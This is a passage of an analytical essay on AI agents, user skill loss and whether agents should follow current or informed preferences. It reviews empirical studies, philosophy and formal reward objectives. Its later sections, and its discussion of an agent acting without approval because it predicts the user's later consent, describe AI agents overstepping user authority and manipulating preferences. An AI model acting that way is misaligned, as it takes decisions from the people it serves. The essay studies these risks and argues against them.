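METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, came across this kind of preference while measuring how AI tools affect developers' speed. In its first trial, in early 2025, AI tools made experienced open-source developers take 19% longer over their tasks. The second trial began in August 2025 and collected data from 57 developers. They listed the tasks they intended to do, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

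30% to 50% of the developers METR surveyed said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Others declined to take part at all, and one participant completed none of the tasks where AI was not allowed.

The missing tasks were probably the ones where AI helped most, which makes AI look less useful than it is. Suppose 100 tasks would each take ten hours by hand, and AI makes no difference to 70 of them but cuts the other 30 to two hours each. AI then saves 24% of the total time. If developers hold back 20 of those 30 tasks, it appears to save only 10%. METR's raw estimates were an 18% reduction in time for returning developers and 4% for new ones, and both confidence intervals included zero. METR regards these estimates as a likely lower bound on the time AI saves, and is redesigning the study. The options it lists include shorter and more intensive experiments,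 higher pay and tasks set by the researchers.

The developers' reluctance is weak evidence of dependence. One developer avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. The work may always have taken 20 hours by hand, in which case only $A$ has changed. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber, which is unpleasant even for someone who walks as well as ever. METR had also cut the pay from 150 to 50 dollars an hour. It thinks that higher expectations of AI were the main reason for the reluctance, but that the pay cut probably contributed.

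### Programming skill after using AI

To find out whether people lose skill, researchers have to test them without AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 developers to learn an unfamiliar Python library with or without an AI chat assistant. The developers had up to 35 minutes for two coding tasks, then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (0.74 standard deviations) and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which test a skill Maya needs to check her agent's code.

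Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who relied on it to write or debug their code averaged under 40%, while those who asked for explanations or asked it only conceptual questions averaged at least 65%. But each group had only two to seven people, and they chose their own approach, so the higher scorers may simply have been keener to learn.

These developers had never used the library before, so they failed to gain a skill rather than losing one. Bergh and Vassar (2026) tested 55 computer science students in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, with a similar result. Students with ChatGPT wrote better code than those with ordinary web search (89% against 69%) but recalled less about it straight afterwards (41% against 53%). The gap was about the same 48 hours later, so the ChatGPT group had learned less rather than forgotten faster. Maya should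 therefore worry most about the parts of her software that the agent wrote, since she may never have understood them.

Fractions are a better test of lost skill, because most adults have already learned them. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some participants an AI assistant for a series of fraction problems and then took it away. In the second experiment, which analyzed 585 people, the AI group solved 71% of the last three problems and the control group 77%, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. The gap was larger in the first experiment (0.45), but the way weak participants were excluded may have removed more of them from the control group.

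Even this gap may not mean the AI group lost skill, since the control group had just practised on 11 problems that the AI group could hand to the AI. The AI group may also have become less willing to try. In the first experiment, it skipped 20% of the final problems and the control group skipped 11%, but in the second the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Participants weren't paid more for right answers, so they had little reason to struggle once they had seen how easily the AI could solve the problems. Maya has more reason to persist because her clients pay her.

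All these effects appeared within about an hour or, at most, two days. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) warns that such experiments don't by themselves establish durable skill loss, and cites another experiment that detected no later loss. Usage records can't establish it either, because they show what people produce with AI, not whether they are becoming more able to work alone (Fan, 2026, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*). In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, people performed better with AI than they did afterwards without it. So Maya can't infer from good work done with her agent that she could still do it herself.

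### Doctors who used AI for months

The longest studies come from colonoscopy, where software can highlight possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Polish study of 19 endoscopists by Budzyń and colleagues. Before their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, the rate in colonoscopies done without AI was 22.4% (odds ratio 0.69). Other changes between the two periods may account for some of the drop.

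A Norwegian trial found that doctors did not become significantly worse at finding polyps after they stopped using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often each doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among the less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after its removal. Among the experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its starting point.

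For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93 (95% interval 0.76 to 1.12) before adjusting for differences between patients. A modest loss of skill is possible, but one as large as in Poland is unlikely. However, AI had not helped these doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it. AI did help the less experienced doctors, but they were also gaining practice over the 17 months between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

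Pedersen and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the loss may be temporary. The Polish doctors did some procedures without AI while still using it for others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Maya is more like the Polish doctors if she writes the occasional email while her agent handles the rest. She might write those emails badly but still recover her skill within weeks if she went back to writing all of them herself.

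### A job rebuilt around the agent

Maya can also become dependent without getting worse at her work. Suppose she used to answer 20 emails a day at three minutes each. With the agent's help she takes on more clients, and now gets 60. Answering them all herself would take three hours a day instead of one, even though she writes each as quickly as before. She could reduce her dependence by hiring an assistant or dropping some clients, but not by practicing.

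Developers' accounts suggest that this kind of change is common. Of 331 Microsoft developers surveyed for *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), 36.9% described using AI for work they couldn't do before, and 12.4% described new kinds of work, mostly building for AI agents and directing them. Without delegating, they might not do this work at all. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers reported that when working with AI they focused less deeply, used a debugger less, had less control over design and switched tasks more. They reported practically no change in how often they solved hard problems independently, though this result only just met the researchers' threshold for that conclusion.

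When software engineers in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026) described working without language models, they mainly mentioned lost time. One expected to spend longer "having to find everything by myself". The engineers seem more likely to have reorganised their work around a fast tool than to have lost skills, but people may not know they have lost a skill until they try to use it.

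### Caring less, and approving at the time

There is little direct evidence that delegating makes people care less about doing a task themselves. In Bergh and Vassar's study, students with ChatGPT considered 45% of their code their own, compared with 81% for students without it, but they may have been accurately reporting who wrote the code. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 72% of developers said that agents made coding more enjoyable, though they may still miss writing the code themselves. Researchers could measure $w$ by asking people how much time or money they would give up to do a task themselves if the result were equally good, then asking again after months of delegation.

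A user's approval doesn't show whether her choices still reflect what she cares about. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026), a study by Anthropic and academic researchers, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs of disempowerment. It defines a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own or her actions don't fit her values. Transcripts seldom show whether this has happened, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for it, for example when someone asks the AI to script a message to a partner and seems to send it unchanged. Severe potential for each of these three problems appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Moderate or severe potential was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software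 (under 1%).

The researchers also analysed over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values, often including expressions of regret. Some had sent messages drafted by the AI and then said things like "it wasn't me". But when users had apparently adopted false beliefs, the share was still above average, presumably because they hadn't noticed that the beliefs were false.

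These ratings don't track the same people from approval to regret. Each covers a whole conversation, and the researchers could detect regret only if the user expressed it there. Regret was also one of the signs they looked for, so the low ratings in that group partly result from how it was identified. Still, the high ratings elsewhere are a good reason not to treat a user's approval at the time as proof that she has handed over only what she meant to. The risk could be greater with an agent, because Maya's agent can send the message before she notices that it doesn't sound like her.

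### Skills worth losing

People have always dropped skills they no longer needed. *Agents That Teach* (2026) cites research linking satellite navigation to weaker spatial memory and spell checkers to weaker spelling, and presents both as warnings about coding agents. Yet most people who rely on these tools would presumably accept the trade if someone explained it to them. Sharma and colleagues don't count the loss of a skill as disempowering in itself, as when someone can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They count the loss as disempowering only if the person needed the skill to see the world accurately, judge what matters to her or act on it.

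By that standard, Maya can safely forget the syntax of a programming language, but she should keep her ability to judge which promises her business can keep. Her understanding of code falls in between, because she needs enough of it to notice the agent's mistakes. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, cite earlier research showing that the better an automated system performs, the less prepared people are to take over from it. In some of the 695 incidents they collected, supervision lapsed while the agent was still working as expected.

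Whether a skill is worth maintaining depends partly on how often the agent fails. Suppose two hours of practice a month would keep Maya's catch rate at 80% instead of 40%. If her time is worth 24 dollars an hour, the practice costs her 576 dollars a year. With 5,000 actions a year, a 2% failure rate and a loss of 50 dollars per failure, it saves her 2,000 dollars a year. If the failure rate drops to 0.4%, reviewing an action isn't worth the 20 cents it costs, even at the higher catch rate, so the practice saves her nothing. She could then reasonably let the skill go, unless she also needs it to catch rare disasters or to work when the agent is unavailable.

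### Testing whether Maya is dependent

Suppose Maya now says that she never wants to fix her own software again. Taking the agent away for a few days would show how much she relies on it. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) used this method with knowledge workers, who kept diaries during four days without language models. What Maya can do without the agent would be more informative than her annoyance, because she would also be annoyed if she had made a considered choice and someone overrode it. If she finishes the repair in about an hour, she still has the skill, but if it takes her all day, or she can't tell whether her fix works, she has lost some of it. Asking her to look carefully for planted faults would also separate lost skill from falling attention, since someone who had merely stopped looking should find them.

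She may have lost the skill but delegate for another reason. To test this, she could regain the skill through a few weeks of paid practice, with a lighter workload, and then choose again. If she takes the repairs back, she was dependent. If she can do them in an hour and still hands them over, lost skill isn't the reason, and neither is her workload if it is still light. The practice has to last until she is good at the work again, because people may stop enjoying a task when they do it badly, and she might have mistaken that for a change in what she values.

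With many users, researchers could test the role of lost skill without having to restore it. They could randomly assign half of a group of new users to do one repair in five by hand, test everyone's skill after six months, and then let everyone choose freely how much to delegate. If the group that kept its skill delegates just as much as the other group, lost skill isn't causing the preference for delegating. The researchers would also need to ask both groups how reliable they think the agent is, since people who do some of the work themselves may notice more of its mistakes.

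People can also choose dependence after careful thought. Someone who sells her car and moves next to a railway station depends on the trains, but she may have thought it through and be glad of the choice. Maya's case would be similar if she had known that her skill would fade, kept a developer on call for emergencies and still wanted the arrangement after a bad week. But if she discovered that her skill had faded only when the agent was down and a client was waiting, she would have good reason to reconsider her preference. Whether the agent should follow that preference is a separate question.

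## Whether an agent should follow current or informed preferences

In her first week, Maya approves every email before the agent sends it. Suppose its developer knows that most users like her stop doing this within six months. The agent could save her the trouble by sending routine replies without asking now. The argument for letting it do so has four steps:

1. In six months, Maya will want the agent to send routine replies without asking.
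2. By then, she will know more about the agent than she does now.
3. When two of a person's preferences conflict, the better-informed one has more authority.
4. The agent may therefore send routine replies without asking now.

The argument uses Maya's later preference as a stand-in for her informed preference. But the two can differ, because other things besides her knowledge will change in six months.

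### Predicting what Maya will want

Other users' behaviour is a weak guide to what one person will want. Experienced Claude Code users had full auto-approve on only a little over 40% of the time, so a prediction that Maya would have it on in a given session would probably be wrong. A narrower prediction could be more accurate, such as that 90% of users like Maya will come to want routine replies sent without asking. But if the agent acted on that prediction for 1,000 new users, it would send emails for 100 people who would never have authorised them and 900 who don't want this yet. Asking each of them once would take 30 seconds per person, or about eight hours in total. The agent is therefore better off using the prediction to decide when to ask than using it to avoid asking.

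Acting on a prediction can also make it come true. If the agent starts sending replies in the first week, Maya may get out of the habit of reading them and fill the time with new clients, and so end up wanting what the developer predicted.

*Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) discusses the same problem with nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing options. Thaler and Sunstein proposed judging a nudge by whether people later think it made them better off. But suppose a government nudges someone who prefers a childless life into adopting. The new parent loves the child and approves of the nudge, but only because becoming a parent changed their values. By Thaler and Sunstein's test, an agent could justify taking over Maya's correspondence as long as she ended up content.

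### Whether she will really know more

After six months, Maya will have seen thousands of the agent's actions, but she will have learned from them only if she paid attention. If in the third week she began approving requests without reading them, she may want the agent to stop asking more out of habit than because of what she has learned about it. To find out, someone could tell her the agent's true failure rate, show her a few bad drafts she had approved, and ask whether she still wants it to stop asking.

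People also give inconsistent answers over much shorter periods. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in up to five sessions over as long as two weeks. The patients differed in up to eight respects, such as time on the waiting list and number of dependent children. Each session had 60 choices, including six that came up twice in every session. The analysis covers the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

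On average, participants departed from their usual answer to a repeated choice 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the trade-off was harder. If $d$ is the rate of departure and each answer is independent, two answers from the same person disagree with probability $2d(1-d)$, or 11% to 32% here. These rates include repeats within a session as well as across sessions, so some of the changes may be momentary noise.

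Unstable participants were also harder to predict. One type of model, trained separately on each person's choices, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 least stable people than for the 147 most stable. In three of the four tests, the error rate for the least stable group also rose significantly with the number of choices made since training.

These participants made decisions about imaginary patients, whereas Maya sees the results of her emails, so her preferences may be steadier. More relevant to her, Keswani and colleagues couldn't tell which changes an AI should respect. Two groups totaling 196 people came to rely on fewer of the patients' features on average. They may have been tired, in which case their earlier, more careful choices might be the better guide. Or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the AI should follow their later choices.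 The researchers conclude that choices alone can't settle this and call for data on people's reasons. Maya's approval log can't settle it either, because it records her choices without her reasons.

### Later beliefs and later values

Suppose instead that Maya pays attention throughout, and in six months has a reasonable, well-informed wish for the agent to act without asking. It still doesn't follow that she should want this now. *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (Harman, 2009) examines how people make decisions by considering whether they will later be glad of them. This reasoning can work well, for example when it persuades someone to finish a paper instead of going to the cinema. It seems to rely on a principle that Harman calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference in future, and to be at least as well placed then to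 know and evaluate things, you should have that preference now.

Harman argues that the principle is false. If a 14-year-old conceives now, she will love the child and reasonably be glad she had it. But she doesn't love that child yet, and her life would go much better if she waited, so she shouldn't want to conceive now. Harman's example of someone considering joining the Army Reserves is closer to Maya's situation. This person would become tougher and more respectful of authority, and would come to value both traits, but doesn't value them now. Harman thinks that later approval isn't a good reason to enlist.

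The corresponding principle for beliefs is more plausible because, as Harman notes, beliefs always aim at the truth. If Maya knew that in six months she would have good evidence for a 1% failure rate, she should adopt that estimate today. The agent can therefore defer to her later beliefs without deferring to her later values.

The checking rule from earlier shows the difference. Maya checks an email if $pL + v > c$, where a bad email wastes ten minutes of her time ($L$) and checking takes 30 seconds ($c$). This time, suppose having the final say ($v$) is worth 40 seconds to her at first and five seconds after six months.

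| | Failure rate she assumes | Value of the final say | $pL + v$ | Does she check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya today | 10% | 40 s | 100 s | Yes |
| Maya today, if she knew the true rate | 1% | 40 s | 46 s | Yes |
| Maya in six months | 1% | 5 s | 11 s | No |

Maya's informed preference today is to keep checking. She will stop in six months only because she will care less about having the final say, so what she learns by then gives the agent no reason to stop asking now. If the final say were worth only 15 seconds to her, as in the first example, learning the true failure rate alone would change her mind.

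An agent that made Maya stop caring about the final say over emails wouldn't necessarily make her better off, even though she would then be easier to satisfy. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* considers a pill that makes a happy person give up her most important desires and attachments but increases her lifetime wellbeing. It argues that taking the pill could be worse for her if she would rather honour the attachments she has. The final say over emails is a much smaller matter, but the same reasoning may apply.

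### Why better information might give a preference authority

The third step of the argument has a long history in philosophy. Mill held that people who are fully acquainted with two options are the best judges of them, and in six months Maya will have tried both reviewing and delegating. In his 1979 book *A Theory of the Good and the Right*, Richard Brandt considered a desire rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts.

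*Moral Realism* (Railton, 1986) defines something as good for a person, A, if an idealised version of him, A+, would want A to want it, supposing that A+ were about to find himself in A's situation. A+ has full knowledge of himself and his circumstances and makes no errors in reasoning. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

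It matters that A+ gives advice for A's situation. Maya-Plus would know which drafts were bad without reviewing them, but she would also know that the ordinary Maya wouldn't, so she might well want Maya to keep checking. An agent that copied what a perfectly informed user would do for herself would wrongly skip the review.

Sobel argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that the full-information approach is unworkable. A summary on the forum LessWrong, co-written by crazy88, sets out the objections. One is that each person has many idealised selves. A fully informed Maya from this month might disagree with a fully informed Maya from next year, and any method of choosing between them needs its own defence. The objections also rely on the claim that living one way can leave a person unable to judge another way of living without bias. Mill's test has the same problem, since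 after six months of delegating, Maya may remember reviewing only as a chore.

Connie Rosati argues that a person may not care what her idealised self wants. Norlin (1995), who reviews Rosati's paper, gives the example of someone who bluntly points out her friends' faults. Her idealised self would need empathy to understand how the friends feel, but if she lacks empathy herself, the idealised self's concerns may not move her. Rosati also doubts that one idealised self could fully appreciate very different lives and still have enough of a personality to prefer one of them.

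David Velleman argued against Brandt that people can vividly represent the same facts in different ways, and that what they want may depend on the representation. Maya could see the failure rate as a percentage or read the worst of the last 200 emails. Both would be accurate, but the email might make her more cautious.

A view on which a person's desires determine what is good for her must also explain why her ignorance should matter. David Enoch compares adding information to charging a watch's battery, which makes sense because the correct time doesn't depend on the watch. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that information gives people an accurate idea of what they are choosing. This reply fits Maya's case well, because if she thinks the agent fails ten times as often as it does, she is rejecting something much worse than it actually offers.

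Most of these objections are less serious for an agent, which needs only a reasonably good guide, than for a definition of what is good for a person, which has to be right in every case. Norlin also points out that Rosati's arguments apply to accounts that require full information, not to those that require only as much as a person is capable of knowing. For routine replies, Maya mainly needs to know how often they fail, how serious the failures are and how long checking takes. The third step is therefore plausible when the two preferences differ because of such facts, but much less so when her values have changed.

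### Weighing present and future selves

When a person's values change, it's unclear which ones should guide a decision. The philosopher L. A. Paul uses "transformative" to describe experiences that change a person's core values, such as becoming a parent. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021), Pettigrew favours basing such choices on a weighted average of how much the person's past, present and future selves value each outcome.

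Suppose Maya now rates delegating her email four points worse than reviewing it, but would rate it six points better after six months of delegating. Leave out her past selves and let $w$ be the weight of her present self. Delegating then comes out ahead if

$$-4w + 6(1-w) > 0, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad w < 0.6.$$

It isn't obvious what the weight $w$ should be, and if the developer could choose it, it could easily get the answer it wanted. The calculation also assumes that a point means the same to both selves.

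Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, proposes a different standard, which judges a life by how a person feels about it while she is leading it, not by how she would have felt about it had she never led it. By this standard, if Maya would rate her life at 8 as someone who delegates and at 6 as someone who reviews, she should delegate, whatever she thinks of delegating today. Terlazzo, in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* (2018), argues that the same adapted preference can be bad for someone when judged from one point in time and unobjectionable when judged from another.

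Maya could get different advice from these theories, but none of them implies that someone else may choose for her. Unlike a prospective parent, who can't try out having a child, she can let the agent answer two friendly clients for a week, see how she likes it and change her mind. A week is too short to reveal slow effects such as lost skill, but it would give her much better evidence than other users' behaviour.

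### Being right about Maya and having her permission

Even if the first three steps are correct, the fourth doesn't follow. Lonnie would be better off with clear fluids, but that doesn't entitle a waiter to bring him water when he orders milk. The waiter can only tell him that milk is a bad idea.

Pettigrew finds a similar gap in the ethics of nudging. Some people want to make their own choices, even if they choose badly. They may be glad of what they chose but not of being nudged into it, so Pettigrew says the test must cover the nudge as well as the choice. Maya felt this way about the deadline email, since she could live with the new date but wanted to decide it herself. An agent that sends an email without approval also goes further than a nudge, because the user can no longer choose not to send it.

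An agent may sometimes act without permission when it can't ask. Suppose Maya is on a flight and her website starts exposing clients' card numbers. The agent could reasonably take the site offline, because waiting would be harmful, she would almost certainly agree, and she can reverse the decision when she lands. None of these reasons applies to sending a routine reply while she is at her desk.

Unnecessary approvals take her about 21 hours over six months, at 30 seconds each and 20 emails a day. But the agent could save most of that time by asking in the second week whether she still wants to see routine replies, so the lost time is a reason to ask her early.

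### The case for current preferences

Maya has good reason to insist that the agent follow what she wants now. The emails go out in her name, and she loses the client if they are wrong. She can correct the agent immediately if it misunderstands her present wishes, but she can't easily disprove a prediction about what she will want next spring. If a predicted preference were enough to authorise an action, a developer that profits when users delegate more would also have an incentive to predict that they will want to. The agent can still adapt by following her new preference once she has it.

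In practice, though, an agent follows the last preference it recorded, which may be out of date. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a population whose AI assistants pull users towards an outdated picture of their values. If the assistants don't adapt, users can get stuck with values that no longer suit their circumstances, which the paper calls value lock-in. The pull is an assumption of the model, so the result isn't evidence that real agents exert it. But the possibility is a good reason for Maya's agent to check occasionally that its record is still right.

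Fatigue is a harder problem. Suppose that after 60 requests in one day, Maya switches off every check at 11pm, including those for payments and deletions. She wants this now, but will probably regret it in the morning. Her situation resembles Pettigrew's cases of temptation, such as someone who logs on to social media planning to stay for five minutes, then wants to stay for 30 and later wishes they hadn't. People tend to side with the earlier preference in such cases. Pettigrew suggests this may be because the change is brief and depends on the situation. When a change lasts, as it does for new parents, people are less inclined to dismiss the later preference.

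At 11pm, the agent can't tell whether Maya's change of mind will last. It could apply her new setting for the night and ask again the next day. If the setting were permanent and she forgot about it, the agent would take about 5,000 unreviewed actions in the next year, compared with at most a few dozen if it expired in the morning. If she did want to keep it, she could renew it in a few seconds.

One night without checks is still too long for actions that could ruin her business. Strictly following her current preference would allow them anyway, which is the main weakness of the view.

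### When Maya grants too much autonomy

Users might also want to give an agent less autonomy if they were better informed. Suppose Maya lets the agent send every email, but would want to review commitments to clients if she knew that about 1.2% of them go wrong. Asking about an email she would have let through takes some of her time, but sending one she would have stopped takes the decision away from her. So when the agent is unsure what she would want, it has more reason to ask than to send the email.

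However, asking helps only if she pays attention. By the earlier threshold rule, reviewing commitments at this failure rate is worthwhile only if she catches more than a third of the bad ones. If she switched off the checks because she was exhausted, more prompts could make things worse. The agent would do better to hold commitments until morning if they can wait.

Maya might object that the agent is being paternalistic, since she has already told it not to ask. Pettigrew distinguishes means paternalism, which steers people towards better ways of achieving what they already want, from ends paternalism, which steers them towards goals that someone else considers better. If Maya wants to keep her promises and doesn't know how often the agent gets dates wrong, telling her helps her achieve her own goal. But she may already know and have decided that free evenings are worth an occasional awkward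 phone call. If the agent then keeps asking because its developer thinks she should care more, it is engaging in ends paternalism.

Mistakes and preferences can be hard to tell apart because people disagree about what counts as irrational. One of Pettigrew's examples is someone who saves little for retirement because they care much less about their future self than their present one. Whether nudging them to save more corrects a mistake or overrides a preference depends on whether it's irrational to discount the future so heavily. Likewise, if Maya ignores a small risk of disaster, she may be misjudging the odds or willing to take the risk.

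Warning the user once, with the figures, is easy to justify because it takes little time and leaves the decision to her. Repeating the warning after she has made an informed choice is much harder to justify, unless something relevant has changed, such as the model behind the agent.

### Combining current and informed preferences

As a compromise, an agent could stay within the person's current preference when it acts and use the informed preference to decide what to recommend. After 200 clean replies, the agent could tell Maya its record and ask whether she still wants to approve routine ones. It would keep asking for approval until she said otherwise. But advice can also steer people, especially if the agent mentions its successes more often than its failures.

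Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tested conversations meant to help people work out what they want. Participants judged examples of an agent's behaviour. A language model then suggested which features they seemed to care about and which others they might consider. Across two studies with 30 participants in total, using these conversations made predictions of participants' later judgements 9–12% more accurate than a method without reflection did. Participants made those judgements after the conversation, so it may have changed their preferences as well as revealed them.

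Maya could also decide in advance how changes in her preferences should count. In her first week, while she is still attentive, she might write rules for the agent. It should suggest more autonomy only after 200 clean replies, not counting any she approved in under two seconds, and it should get her explicit agreement before it does more. These rules would make it harder to mistake habituation for learning.

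However, she may change her mind about the rules too. Pettigrew raises this problem for the idea that people should settle conflicts between their preferences by asking which ones they would prefer to have, since their answer may change along with the preferences. After six months, Maya might find the two-second rule fussy and want to drop it, and the agent would again have to choose between her earlier and later wishes.

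A third option is to let Maya's earlier commitments bind her. In the social media example, the person could install an app that logs them off after five minutes. Maya could require a 24-hour delay before any change that lets the agent make payments or delete files without approval. The delay would protect her from a decision made late at night, but less well from habituation, which can last for months.

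Longer commitments are harder to defend. According to the theory of resolute choice, a person should make the plan that best fits her present preferences and then stick to it. Pettigrew objects that this seems to make it irrational ever to form new preferences and act on them. Parfit argues in *Later selves and moral principles* (1973) that past commitments become less binding as a person's psychological connections to her earlier self weaken. On this view, a rule Maya made last week should usually bind her more than one she made ten years ago.

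The first compromise is the best default, because it lets Maya benefit from the agent's information and still decide for herself. Advance rules can help the agent choose when to suggest a change. A binding delay makes sense for the few actions that could do severe damage, as long as she chose it herself and can still remove it after waiting.

### What developers tell their models to do

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have each published rules that bear on this question. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, gives weight to both current and informed preferences. Anthropic wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview, but also to care about their long-term wellbeing. Under the constitution, whether it's fine for someone to rely on Claude depends heavily on whether they would, on reflection, endorse doing so. For example, one person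 who asks for code may not want to learn programming, while another may want to improve.

OpenAI puts more emphasis on agreement. The September 2025 version of its Model Spec says that a model working independently should stay within a scope the user has agreed to. The scope covers which subgoals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when the model must stop to ask. The model can raise concerns about a user's choice, but should respect the user's final decision.

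Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal reported on in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. The draft requires models to fail a task rather than work around the rules. At the time, Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

All three approaches seem to count against sending Maya's emails now on the grounds that she will probably approve later. They differ more when she has switched off every check. Anthropic's standard gives Claude a reason to ask whether she would endorse that on reflection. Under OpenAI's standard, the model could voice a concern, but her decision would largely settle what it may do. Microsoft's ranking is harder to apply, because a user who knowingly gives up control is in one sense still exercising it, but a user who gives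 it up from exhaustion may not be.

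## Formal objectives for preferences that change

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft wrote their rules in words, but to train a model, developers usually also need a score for it to maximise. Most methods assume that the preferences behind the score stay fixed. Maya's preferences change, partly because of what her agent does, so someone has to decide which preferences the score should reflect. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) expresses this decision mathematically and compares eight possible answers, each of which goes wrong in some cases.

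### A preference that the agent can change

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, usually relies on a model known as a Markov decision process. At each step, the system takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state of the world. Carroll and colleagues add the person's state of mind to get a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process:

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

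$S$ is the set of possible states of the world, $A$ the set of actions and $\Theta$ the set of states of mind the person could be in. Each state of mind $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta(s, a, s')$, which rates taking action $a$ in state $s$ and ending up in $s'$. The transition function $T(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$ gives the probability that the next state of the world is $s'$ and the person's next state of mind is $\theta'$. Since $\theta'$ depends on $a$, the agent's actions can change how the person will judge later actions.

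A reward function can also rate actions taken while the person is in a different state of mind. Today, Maya can judge the emails her agent will send next spring, when she may no longer mind them. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no policy (a rule for choosing actions) is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

They define influence by comparison with an inaction policy, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, under which the agent does nothing. Over $H$ steps, a policy $\pi$ influences the person if it changes how her states of mind are likely to develop:

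$$P(\theta_0, \ldots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) \neq P(\theta_0, \ldots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

An objective creates an incentive to influence preferences if every policy that maximises it influences them. The definition applies even if the influence is an accidental side effect, and it covers good influence, such as a tutor's, as well as manipulation.

### Two versions of Maya

Suppose Maya can be either cautious or accustomed to her agent, and rates its actions as follows:

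| | Agent asks first | Agent acts unasked |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious Maya | 2 | −4 |
| Accustomed Maya | 0 | 5 |

When the agent acts without asking, Maya becomes accustomed from the next step on, and when it asks, she becomes cautious. Asking every time is the closest the agent can come to doing nothing, so it serves as the baseline. The case is normatively ambiguous because cautious Maya thinks the agent should always ask, while accustomed Maya thinks it should always act without asking.

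The next table shows what each of the eight objectives recommends over four steps.

| Objective | Preference that scores each step | If she starts cautious | If she starts accustomed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The one she has at that step | Always act | Always act |
| Final reward | The one she ends up with | Always act | Always act |
| Initial reward | The one she started with | Always ask | Always act |
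| Myopic reward | The one she has now, looking one step ahead | Always ask | Always act |
| Natural shifts reward | The one she would have had under the baseline | Always ask | Act once, then ask |
| Constrained real-time reward | The one she has at that step, which must develop as under the baseline | Always ask | Always ask |
| Privileged reward | One that the developer selects | Depends on the selection | Depends on the selection |
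| ParetoUD | All of them, compared with the baseline | Always ask | Always ask |

### Scoring by the present, final or initial preference

Real-time reward adds up how Maya rates each step at the time:

$$U_{\text{RT}} = R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_1}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \cdots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H)$$

The reason for using this objective is that Maya experiences each moment as the person she is then. Over three steps, always asking scores 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 and always acting scores −4 + 5 + 5 = 6. Over four steps, acting wins by 11 to 8, and no mixture of the two does better. The agent accepts one bad step to make the user easier to please afterwards. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases in which the change is irreversible. If the person's average rating after the change is higher than the best average without it, influencing the person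 becomes optimal once the agent plans far enough ahead.

If cautious Maya knew how the scores would be used, she might rate an unasked action at −40 instead. Acting would still score higher over 16 steps, which is less than a day's emails. Accustomed Maya could respond by raising her own ratings, and Carroll and colleagues point out that such a contest would never settle.

Adding up ratings from different states of mind can even favour something that no version of the person wants. Suppose Maya initially rates being asked at 5 and not being asked at 0, but rates them at 25 and 20 once she is accustomed to the agent acting without asking. Both versions of her prefer being asked. Over two steps, always asking scores 10 (5 + 5), while acting once without asking and then asking scores 25 (0 + 25), because the first action raises her later ratings. Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers to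 argue against real-time reward.

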